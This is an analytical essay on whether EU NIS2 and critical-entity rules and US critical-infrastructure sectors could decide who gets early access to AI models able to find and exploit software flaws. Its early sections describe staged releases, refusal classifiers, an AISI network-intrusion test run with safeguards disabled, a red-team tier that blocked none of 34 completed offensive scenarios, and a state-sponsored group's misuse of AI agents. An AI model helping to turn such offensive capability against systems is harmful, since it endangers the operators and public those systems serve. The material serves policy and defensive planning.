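# Using critical-infrastructure law to decide who gets early access to AI for cyber defense

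## Why early access to cyber-capable AI needs a list of defenders

Some AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. Early access means using such a model before the public can, or using a version that refuses fewer requests than the public one. Two American developers began offering it to selected defenders in 2026, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber. Someone has to choose these defenders, and governments already keep legal categories of organisations whose failure would harm the public, such as water utilities, hospitals and banks. Those categories could also serve as an eligibility list, meaning a rule or roster that determines who may apply for or receive early access. How well they would work depends on who does what when a flaw is discovered, and on what the developer provides.

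### How a flaw becomes an installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability, for example to take control of a machine. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability.

Several parties helped fix recent flaws in network routers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer security incident response team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's routers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, human researchers directed the search and tested the findings on real systems. CERT Polska then coordinated disclosure with MikroTik, which released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. But each router stays open to attack until its operator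 installs the new version.

CERT Polska was the finder here. A finder may also be an employee of the company that makes the software, or an independent researcher who looks for security flaws without working for the system's owner. MikroTik was the supplier, the organisation that makes the products that others use. A hospital or water utility with MikroTik routers on its network is an operator, an organisation that runs an essential service.

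Much widely used software is open source and has no supplier in this sense. Anyone may read and reuse the code, and a maintainer (a person or group that looks after the project) accepts or writes the fixes. Maintainers are often volunteers or nonprofit foundations. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), they may lack the people and money to defend their projects thoroughly.

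AI can add to a maintainer's work as well as lighten it, because someone must first judge whether a reported flaw is real. OpenAI cites a November report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU on a review of 27 software projects with several AI models. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. False alarms were rare, but maintainers, who may work in their spare time, still had to judge all 88 reports, and most of the flaws then needed a fix. According to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, OpenAI sent the developers of the open-source system Linux 304 critical findings with proposed fixes after a search with its restricted model GPT-6 Cyber.

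The last step is for the operator to install the patch. Delay is dangerous because once a patch is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In December 2026 Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take offline any old system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor effectively. He admitted that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

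Different organizations can use the same model for different things. A water utility can use it to look for weak points in its own network, but it usually cannot rewrite the operating system of its routers. The router supplier can rewrite the operating system but cannot install the new version at the utility.

### Why developers release these models in stages

AI models that can find software flaws are called dual-use because they can help both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone preparing a patch or someone preparing a break-in. Even an exploit has a defensive purpose, because it proves that a flaw is real and lets the defender check that the patch works. Developers also cannot easily leave this skill out of a model. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic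 attributes the cybersecurity strength of its model Claude Mythos Preview to a general ability to understand and modify complex software.

Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) describes examples of both uses. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A year earlier, the company had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's tools against roughly 30 targets, with AI agents handling most of the tactical work.

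Developers train their models to refuse plainly malicious requests, and they also run classifiers, which are automatic filters that look for signs of misuse. Both measures also hinder honest security work, because attackers and defenders often word their requests the same way. When the wording doesn't reveal the purpose, developers have to rely more on who is asking. A developer that wants to answer defenders more freely than strangers needs a way to tell them apart, which a list of defenders provides.

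Anthropic said it staged the release of Mythos Preview, starting with a small group, so that defenders would have time to find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published results from a test of how well AI models can attack a simulated company network it had built, called Zero Energy. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to recover a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research systems. AISI planted no route to the password, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete one, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra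 solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two general-purpose OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

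AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do when they don't refuse, not what a member of the public could get from them. The network was small and had no human defenders. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the task easier than AISI had intended. But AISI pointed out that better tooling, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all improve the results. Haigh warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that seems right. The case for controlling access requires only a real difference between the model with and without its safeguards, and a capability that an attacker would want.

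Defenders' head start may be short. In April 2026 the notable result had been Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network, and AISI had not expected any public model to complete Zero Energy that year. Diario TI reports Haigh's estimate that open-weight models will reach this level during 2027. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where its developer can't monitor it, so a list of approved users would then control very little. A selection procedure that takes many months would use up much of the head start.

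### What a defender receives

Sometimes early access means a separate model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026 and limited it to verified customers. In other cases the model is already public and approved defenders get fewer refusals, though how many fewer varies a good deal. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* reports that Anthropic tested its model Opus 5.5 in 50 offensive scenarios at two levels of access. The level for ordinary defensive work blocked 46 of the attempts at some point, while the level for red teams (staff who attack systems with permission, to test them) blocked none and completed 34. This was the company's own test, not an independent audit, but it suggests that two organisations with "access" may be able to do quite different things with the same model.

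Defenders can also benefit from a model without direct access to it. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest arrangement because a user can try to steer the model toward harm. It has been working with security companies on products that run Claude Mythos 5 in the background and deliver only a specific result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. A hospital that buys such a product gets some of the defensive value without having to be on a list for access to the model itself.

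Permission to use a model might be worth very little to a small water utility or a volunteer maintainer without credits to pay for it. Mythos Preview cost participants $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output, and scanning a large body of code takes a great many tokens. Developers therefore hand out credits. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits at the start of its programme. OpenAI began with $10 million in February 2026 and by September had committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, which it announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

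In return, the defender accepts monitoring and conditions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires participants to let the company retain their data so it can watch for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. The two higher levels of access are capped at 75 and 25 users per organisation. Even at the lowest level, organisations must attest that their staff log in with more than a password, and from December 15, 2026 the login method must also resist phishing. OpenAI restricts its equivalent, now called Daybreak, to systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and forbids users from passing the access on to customers.

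### Three decisions and four ways of making them

People who discuss "getting access" tend to treat three decisions as one. The first is who may apply. Anthropic lets individuals, including independent researchers and maintainers, apply for its lowest level of access and reserves the other two levels for organisations. An eligibility list can settle this decision by itself.

OpenAI tells applicants that approval is not automatic, even with a purchase. It considers identity checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security for others. *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, its form for subsidised use, invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and maintainers to apply, but applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Legal status can still count as evidence. Anthropic asks critical infrastructure operators seeking red-team access to provide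 their listing in a sector registry and proof of a working security programme. It also states that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the highest level of access.

The third decision is whom to admit first when places are limited. Places are limited because reviewers have limited time, credits run out, and each new user adds a risk of misuse or theft. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest access level in two days and applications for red-team access in two weeks, but acknowledges that high demand has slowed red-team reviews. The order of admission can matter as much as admission itself. Project Glasswing opened in April 2026 with about 50 participants, including prominent technology companies. Another 150, including power, water and healthcare organisations, joined in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project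 Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations lobbied for places during the two months in between. A legal category with thousands of members would have made many of them eligible, but would not have determined which 50 to admit in April.

There are four main ways to decide who gets early access. A developer could use existing legal categories and open applications to, for example, every essential or important entity under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, or every organisation in the sixteen US critical infrastructure sectors. It could prefer organisations whose fixes protect the most other people and whose staff can use the model well. It could verify each applicant separately, whatever their sector, by checking identity, past work and security controls. Or a government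 could approve organisations by name, a possibility raised by the US executive order of June 2, 2026, which referred to "trusted partners" without defining them. Developers can combine these methods. Anthropic already does so by verifying applicants at every access level and reviewing those for the highest level together with the US government.

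## How EU law decides which organisations are essential or important

The main EU law on the cybersecurity of critical organisations is NIS2, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022). A directive takes effect through national law, so each of the 27 member states has to write its own version. NIS2 requires organisations in certain fields to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents, and it divides them into essential and important entities. Essential entities face stricter supervision. For example, an authority can, as a last resort, ask for an essential entity's chief executive to be temporarily banned from that role.

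Under an earlier law from 2016, each member state chose which organisations to cover, and their choices varied widely. NIS2 replaced most of that discretion with a rule based on what an organisation does and how large it is. A large hospital, for example, is an essential entity because it meets these criteria, without anyone having to select it. An AI developer could therefore often work out whether an applicant qualifies from facts that are fairly easy to check, such as its line of business and number of staff.

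### Activity, size and exceptions

An organisation normally has to be of a type listed in one of the directive's two annexes. Annex I, "sectors of high criticality", covers energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, the management of IT services for other businesses, public administration and space. Annex II adds postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, some manufacturing, research organisations and digital providers (online marketplaces, search engines and social networks). The annexes list particular types of organisation within each sector, so a company that operates public charging points for electric cars counts as part of the energy sector, but a consultancy that advises power companies does not.

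The organisation also has to meet a size threshold, which NIS2 takes from the Commission's Recommendation 2003/361/EC on small and medium-sized enterprises. An enterprise is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and either its annual turnover or its balance sheet total (the value of its assets) is no more than €10 million. It is large if it has 250 staff or more, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet total exceeds €43 million. Any enterprise in between is medium-sized. Article 2(1) of NIS2 covers only medium-sized and large organisations.

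A company's size normally includes the staff and finances of its parent and sister companies, so a 20-person subsidiary of a large group may pass the threshold. States may disregard the group if the subsidiary's systems and services are independent of it. Under the recommendation, publicly controlled enterprises normally cannot be classed as small or medium, but NIS2 does not apply that rule, so a town's water company is classified by its actual size.

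Article 2 then lists organisations that NIS2 covers whatever their size. Some are covered automatically, including public telecoms providers, central government bodies, the registries that run top-level domains such as .eu, and trust service providers, which supply things like electronic signatures. Others depend on a government's judgement. Under Article 2(2)(b) to (e), NIS2 applies to a small organisation if it is the country's only provider of an essential service, if its failure could seriously affect public safety or health or cause wider systemic harm, or if it has particular national or regional importance. States may also choose to include local government and educational institutions. NIS2 does not cover public bodies that work in defence, national security or law enforcement.

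Article 3 sets out which organisations are essential and which are important. Large organisations in Annex I are essential entities. Several other types are essential regardless of size, such as top-level domain registries and central government bodies, as is any organisation that a state identifies as essential under Article 2(2)(b) to (e). Every other organisation covered by the annexes and size rules is an important entity. For example, a food manufacturer with 20,000 staff is an important entity unless its government identifies it as essential, because food is in Annex II.

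### Five invented cases

A hospital with 3,000 staff is an essential entity under NIS2. Healthcare providers are listed in Annex I and the hospital is above the 250-staff threshold, so Article 2(1) brings it within the directive and Article 3(1)(a) makes it essential.

A managed service provider installs, runs or maintains computer systems for other businesses, often remotely. One with 60 staff is an important entity under Article 3(2), because Annex I includes its activity and it passes the size threshold in Article 2(1) but isn't large. It would be essential if its turnover and balance sheet both exceeded the upper limits. Classing the company as important is a little odd, since it may have administrator access to the networks of several essential entities. A government worried about this could identify it as essential under Article 3(1)(e).

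The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A DNS provider with 8 staff is well below the size threshold, but Article 2(2)(a)(iii) covers DNS providers of any size and Article 3(1)(b) makes them essential. The 8-person company therefore ranks above the 60-person one, provided it answers DNS queries for the public or for other organisations. A company that only registers domain names for customers is also subject to NIS2, under Article 2(4), but that doesn't make it essential or important.

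A water company with 30 staff is outside NIS2 unless its government brings it in. Annex I covers drinking water suppliers, but this one is too small for Article 2(1). Its pipes and reservoirs may well be worth more than €10 million, but its turnover would have to exceed €10 million too. The government could include it under Article 2(2)(c) if a failure could seriously affect public health, or under Article 2(2)(e) because of its importance to the region. It would then be essential under Article 3(1)(e) or important under Article 3(2), depending on how the government identified it. NIS2 could therefore apply differently to identical water companies in different member states.

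The volunteer-run encryption library is outside NIS2 because neither annex includes writing or maintaining software as such. A library is ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. The annexes do include trust service providers, but those provide a service, while the volunteers only publish code. A company with 2,000 staff that did nothing but maintain the same library would also be outside NIS2. The exceptions in Article 2(2) apply only to types of organisation in the annexes, so a government could not use them to add the library even if it concluded that a flaw in it would endanger every bank in the country. The volunteers may also be excluded because Article 6(38) defines an entity as a natural or legal person, and an informal group may be neither.

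### What the national registers contain

The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave member states until 17 April 2025 to list their essential and important entities, along with companies that register domain names. Under Article 3(4), each organisation must supply its name, address, email addresses and telephone numbers, its sector where one applies, the other member states where it provides relevant services, and its IP ranges (the blocks of internet addresses it uses). It must report any changes within two weeks, and the state must review the list at least every two years.

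These details help an authority find and contact an organisation during an attack. They don't show how good its security is or whether it employs anyone who could use a model that finds vulnerabilities. States may ask for more, but NIS2 doesn't require them to.

Organisations send their details to the competent authority, the national body that supervises them. Article 3 doesn't require the authority to publish its list, and there is a reason to keep it private, since names matched with IP ranges would be useful to an attacker. Authorities tell the Commission how many essential and important entities they have in each sector. They also report how many small or otherwise exceptional entities they identified under Article 2(2)(b) to (e), with the legal ground and type of service. If the Commission asked before 17 April 2025, states could also send the names of these exceptional entities, but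 they didn't have to.

A developer in San Francisco therefore can't look up a Portuguese water company in a single EU list. The developer would have to apply the test itself, accept proof from the applicant, or ask the Portuguese authority, which has no duty under Article 3 to answer. The EU agency ENISA keeps a central registry, but only of certain internet and digital businesses, such as DNS, cloud and managed service providers.

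### How many organisations, and how late the states are

The Commission collects national figures that should add up to an EU total, but its January 2026 proposal to amend NIS2 doesn't give one. The widely cited figure of around 160,000 organisations goes back to Bart Groothuis, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on NIS2, who used it when Parliament approved the law in November 2022. No state had drawn up a list by then, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate. Even if the true number is half that, NIS2 covers hundreds of times as many organisations as the 200 or so that Anthropic had admitted to Project Glasswing by June 2026.

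Member states had until 18 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, according to the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies*, but many were late. In May 2025 the Commission was still sending formal warnings to 19 of the 27. Germany's law took effect only on 6 December 2025, according to Hessel and Schneider's *Cybersecurity*, over thirteen months after the deadline and over seven months after the lists were due. A developer that had opened early access to "NIS2 entities" in the summer of 2025 would have had trouble identifying which German companies were eligible.

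Countries also differ in practical capacity. InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026) summarises the agency's latest assessment, in which EU members averaged 71.53 out of 100 for the maturity of their cybersecurity capabilities. National computer security incident response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks, averaged only 54.76, with wide differences between states. Seventeen states had a national policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (telling the supplier about a flaw privately before publishing it), up from seven in 2024, which left ten without one. These figures measure capability, not legal compliance, but they suggest that organisations with the same NIS2 status get quite different amounts of public support depending on their country.

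### Critical entities, which governments identify one by one

Governments still pick organisations individually under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the companion law to NIS2. That directive covers threats to essential services such as natural disasters, accidents and terrorism, while NIS2 covers cybersecurity. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2025) sets out the directive's text and later proposals to amend it.

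Each state had to identify its critical entities by 17 July 2026. Belonging to a listed category is necessary but not sufficient. Under Article 6, the organisation must provide an essential service, operate and have its infrastructure in that country, and be one where an incident would significantly disrupt essential services. Article 7 tells officials what to consider when they judge that disruption:

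- the number of users who rely on the service;
- how far other sectors depend on it;
- how severe and how long the harm would be;
- the organisation's market share;
- the area affected, including whether it is isolated, as an island is;
- whether people could get the service in another way.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive sets no minimum size for a critical entity, so the 30-person water company could qualify if it were, say, the only supplier on an island. NIS2 covers every critical entity regardless of size (Article 2(3)) and classes it as essential (Article 3(1)(f)), so the company would then be an essential entity despite falling below the ordinary threshold. The authorities that identify critical entities must send the names to their NIS2 counterparts within a month. The encryption library still wouldn't qualify, because a critical entity must also belong to a category in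 the Resilience Directive's annex, and volunteer software maintenance isn't one.

The state must tell each organisation within a month that it is a critical entity. A developer could ask to see that notice, if national secrecy rules allow it, and would have an official decision about that organisation. Under NIS2 the developer would usually have only a general rule and the applicant's own reading of it. But the decision is about how much harm the organisation's failure would do, and the criteria don't include the skills of its security staff. Here too, the Commission receives the number of critical entities in each sector and for each service, but states don't have to send the names. States need to review their lists only every four years, and developers have been releasing new models much more often than that.

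### The amendments under discussion

On 20 January 2026, about six weeks after the German law took effect, the European Commission proposed changing which organisations count as essential or important. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) presents the changes as a way to simplify compliance and attributes them partly to requests from states and businesses.

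The broadest change concerns small mid-caps, companies somewhat larger than medium-sized ones. A 2025 Commission recommendation defines them as having fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Organisations of this size in Annex I would generally move from essential to important. For example, a hospital with 400 staff would usually become important, while the one with 3,000 would remain essential. However, the draft keeps the rule that makes medium-sized public telecoms providers essential. Read literally, it would make a provider with 60 staff essential but one with 400 only important. This looks like a drafting slip that legislators could easily correct.

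NIS2 would no longer cover small DNS providers, because the ordinary size threshold would apply to them. Of the five invented cases, only the result for the 8-person DNS provider would change. It would go from essential to outside the law, unless its government brought it back under Article 2(2)(b) to (e).

The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament* (2026) would remove some organisations from NIS2's scope and add others. It would remove electricity producers with a total capacity of 1 megawatt or less, which would help companies in other trades that also sell a little solar power. It would also remove chemical distributors, chemical manufacturers without certain registration duties, and some providers of long-term care. Operators of undersea data cables that NIS2 doesn't already cover would join the digital infrastructure sector. Providers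 of the EU's digital identity wallets, which let people prove who they are online, would become essential entities whatever their size, as would companies that run strategic infrastructure with both military and civilian uses.

The proposal would also make the lists easier for officials to use. National contact points would forward the details of every essential and important entity to ENISA, which would hold one registry for the whole EU. The draft gives national authorities access to parts of the registry but doesn't give AI developers any, though ENISA could confirm an applicant's status if legislators allowed it. Organisations could also obtain a certificate of their "cyber posture" to show that they meet NIS2's security requirements, which would be better evidence about an applicant than its place on a list.

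Two other packages affect the same laws but don't change which organisations are on the lists. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would let organisations report incidents through a single EU portal. Governments agreed their position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the package is not yet law. The European Parliament has also approved changes to the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, by 575 votes to 46 with 34 abstentions. The changes give small mid-caps the guidance and expert support that smaller critical entities can already get, according to Fakti.bg's *Vigenin*.

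The January proposal on NIS2 has made less progress. It went to Parliament's industry committee together with a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the law that governs ENISA and EU security certificates (Digital Watch, *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*). In June 2026 Parliament was still preparing its position on the NIS2 changes, according to an automated tracker, BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*. The provisional timetable for the Cybersecurity Act has the committee voting in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*).

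That text is also still changing. *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026) reports that governments have just dropped a clause that would have let the EU label whole countries as cyber threats. Even if the NIS2 changes keep pace with the Cybersecurity Act, Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final version. States would then have twelve months to put it into national law, so the present boundaries will probably last into 2028.

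## Why the sixteen US sectors are categories and not a roster

The United States has a legal definition of critical infrastructure, sixteen sectors set by presidents, and some narrower lists that are mostly secret. It has no general rule in force like the one in NIS2, which lets an organisation work out its status from its activity and size. A developer that opened early access to "US critical infrastructure" would therefore have to decide for itself which organisations qualified.

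### The definition and the sixteen sectors

Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the ..." that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, public health or safety, or some mix of these (42 U.S.C. § 5195c(e)). The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this wording to counterterrorism worries, when officials wanted to know which things to guard and what would follow if someone destroyed them. The definition therefore applies to a dam or a payment network rather than the organisation that owns it. It fits an eligibility list poorly, because a developer gives access to organisations and people.

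The definition names no sectors. President Obama set the present sixteen in February 2013 in Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21). President Biden replaced that directive in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), as CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* explains, but kept the same sixteen. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that coordinates work across the sectors. A notice from CISA (2026) about public meetings names them all:

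- chemicals
- commercial facilities
- communications
- critical manufacturing
- dams
- the defense industrial base
- emergency services
- energy
- financial services
- food and agriculture
- government facilities
- healthcare and public health
- information technology
- nuclear reactors, materials and waste
- transportation systems
- water and wastewater

Laws attach duties and powers to this framework. Congress created CISA in 2018, and in 2022 it ordered the agency to write rules requiring organisations in the sectors to report cyberattacks. Another law lets the Secretary of Energy give orders to electricity operators during a declared grid emergency. But a president can redraw the sectors with a new directive, without a vote in Congress, so a developer that tied its access rules to them would be relying on a list that could change.

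NSM-22 appears to be in force at the end of 2026, although the Trump administration has changed much of the policy around it. An executive order of March 2025 called on state and local governments to take more responsibility for resilience and asked the National Security Advisor for new policy documents. According to the Congressional Research Service, those documents were still unavailable a year later. In June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded two older directives, but both dealt with the government's own national security systems. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) still traces the sectors to PPD-21 and NSM-22.

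### How an organisation comes to belong

An organisation belongs to a sector because of what it does, and usually no official has to approve or record its membership. A village water system with two employees belongs to the water sector as fully as a company that carries electricity across several states belongs to the energy sector, because the sectors have no ranks like the EU's essential and important entities. Neither has a certificate of membership to show an AI developer. The village could show its state permit and the electricity company its regulatory filings, but these would prove only what business each is in, not that the government considers either one critical.

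The statutory definition is also much narrower than the sectors. A village water system is in the water sector, but it is hardly "so vital to the United States" that its failure would weaken the country. Most companies operate in at least one of the sixteen sectors, according to the National Law Review. According to a brief from Auburn University (2025), there is no consistent understanding of which businesses count as critical infrastructure, and thirty years of broadening the term have made it less useful for setting priorities. A developer that applied the statutory definition would have to judge how much harm each applicant's failure would do, while one that used the sectors would turn away very few companies.

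Even the boundaries of the sectors are unclear. CISA's proposed reporting rule relies on descriptions in older sector plans. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, many of these plans date from 2015 and were not written to define the sectors for regulation. Some companies fall into several sectors. Others, such as cloud providers and data centre operators, support many sectors but do not fit naturally into any of them, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* (Brown, Brown and White, 2026) describes how organisations themselves find it challenging to work out whether they are in a sector. A developer reviewing applications would know less about each business than the applicant does.

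CISA once published something close to an eligibility list based on these categories. Its March 2020 guidelines on critical infrastructure workers were meant to help states and cities decide who could keep going to work when the pandemic closed workplaces. Some business leaders cited the guidelines as authority for staying open, while labour groups and local officials disputed some of those claims. CISA maintained that the guidelines were only advisory. Some states wrote them into their own rules, and state and local authorities then had to settle who qualified. An AI developer would be in much the same position as those authorities. Applicants could cite the federal categories to argue for early access, but the developer would still have to decide whether to grant it.

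### The attempt to list assets

The federal government has tried to list critical infrastructure item by item. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) National Asset Database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, after the department asked states and territories for nominations. It included nuclear power plants and dams, but also petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered subway stations individually. The department's inspector general found many entries that didn't look critical and had no assurance that the database included the assets that were.

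In 2007 Congress required quality controls for the database and a separate classified list of the most important assets. From 2009 officials judged nominations for that list against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and damage to national security. In May 2021 the list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level. Some states had stopped taking part because of the cost or because they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a failure. CISA and others told congressional auditors in 2022 that the results were of little use.

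The thresholds produced a much more selective list than the early database, so the government can draw up a short list when it sets firm criteria. Even a good list would be hard to use for early access, because a developer who knows that a dam is critical still doesn't know whether to give the model to the dam's owner, the contractor that runs its computers or the supplier of its control equipment.

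### Two confidential lists

The first of the two confidential lists comes from section 9 of Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed on the same day as PPD-21. Section 9 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably be expected to have catastrophic regional or national effects on public health or safety, economic security or national security. The secretary must use consistent, objective criteria and may not include commercial information technology products. The secretary updates the list every year and sends it to the president. The department confidentially tells owners and operators that their infrastructure is on the list and why, and they can submit information and ask the department to reconsider.

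An applicant could show this notice to a developer, much as an EU critical entity could show its own. But the developer couldn't check it against a public roster, and there is no current public count of how many organisations have received one.

NSM-22 extended the idea to systemically important entities, which are organisations that own, operate or otherwise control infrastructure whose disruption could cause nationally significant and cascading harm. Cascading harm spreads from one system to others, as when a power cut stops water pumps and then closes hospitals. The idea owes something to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, which coined the term "systemically important critical infrastructure", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Biden’s National Security Memorandum*.

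CISA has to identify these entities regularly with help from other agencies, but the memorandum doesn't prescribe a method. The list is not public, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* notes, and there is no current public count of the entities on it.

Of all the US instruments, this list is the closest in purpose to an eligibility list. Under NSM-22, it is meant to guide federal priorities, including who receives information about risks and "other operational resources". Early access to an AI model could reasonably count as such a resource if the government provided it. A private developer can't see the list, so CISA would have to either confirm an applicant's status or invite the listed organisations itself.

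It is also unclear how much the government now uses the list. In May 2026 Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the agency was working to prioritise the organisations that own and operate critical infrastructure (MeriTalk, *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*), which suggests continued interest in ranking them. The same month, however, *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience* (Jamison, 2026) described a joint effort with the Army that was moving away from designating whole organisations and towards protecting specific military capabilities. If that approach spreads beyond defence, a list of named entities may get less attention and go out of date.

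### The reporting law's test of who is covered

The closest American counterpart to NIS2's combination of activity and size is in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require "covered entities" to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress left the detailed definition of a covered entity to CISA, which published a proposal in April 2024.

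Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) describes two ways an organisation can qualify under the proposal. It can operate in one of the sixteen sectors and exceed the Small Business Administration's size limit for small businesses in its industry. Or it can meet a sector-specific criterion, regardless of its size. These criteria cover some hospitals, communications providers and defence contractors, for example. An organisation that meets a sector's criterion qualifies even if it isn't part of that sector, according to Mondaq.

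The company that carries electricity across several states would almost certainly pass the size test. The village water system would not, so CIRCIA would cover it only if it met a criterion for its sector. The US proposal therefore separates two organisations that the sectors treat alike. Its size thresholds vary by industry because the definition of a small business does, whereas NIS2 mostly uses one set for everyone. A developer would have to find the right industry code for each applicant before applying the size test.

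CISA estimated that the proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 entities, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). That is roughly twice the widely cited estimate for NIS2. About 72,000 of the American entities are defence contractors and subcontractors, the largest group covered by the sector criteria. CISA would not have a roster of the 316,000, because it expects organisations to work out for themselves whether the law applies to them.

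Relying on organisations to identify themselves makes some sense for a reporting duty, because a company that wrongly claims to be covered gains little and takes on extra work. If the same claim could get a company early access to a valuable tool, it would have a reason to make it falsely. A developer would need to check claims that CISA has less reason to doubt.

CIRCIA's coverage is wide because the government wants reports from many organisations, so that it can spot attacks that affect several of them. The Congressional Research Service reports that CISA justified the size threshold by saying that attackers are more likely to target larger organisations and that attacks on them are more likely to cause serious harm.

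The rule is not yet final. CISA missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent a final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review.

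The final rule may cover fewer organisations than the proposal did. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) reports that many commenters asked CISA for clearer definitions and lighter duties, and that the agency gathered more views at meetings in June. A developer could borrow the 2024 test now but might have to change its own rules within months.

### Who speaks for a sector

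Without a roster, a developer might ask someone who knows the sector to vouch for applicants. Each sector has a sector risk management agency, the federal body responsible for working with it. The Department of Energy has this role for energy, and the Environmental Protection Agency has it for water. These agencies know many of the organisations in their sectors, but their role doesn't include certifying who belongs to them.

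Many sectors have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body through which organisations share threat information and help each other. Health-ISAC serves healthcare and WaterISAC serves water utilities. An ISAC can confirm who its members are, but the sector also includes operators that never joined.

Sector coordinating councils, whose members include companies and trade associations, represent owners and operators in discussions with the government. Parallel government councils bring together federal, state and local officials. From 2006 both kinds of council met under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which exempted them from a federal law requiring advisory committees to meet in public. The government published a roster of CIPAC's members online, according to DHS's *The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*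 (2011). The roster named the people and organisations that represented each sector, so most of the operators in a sector would not have appeared on it.

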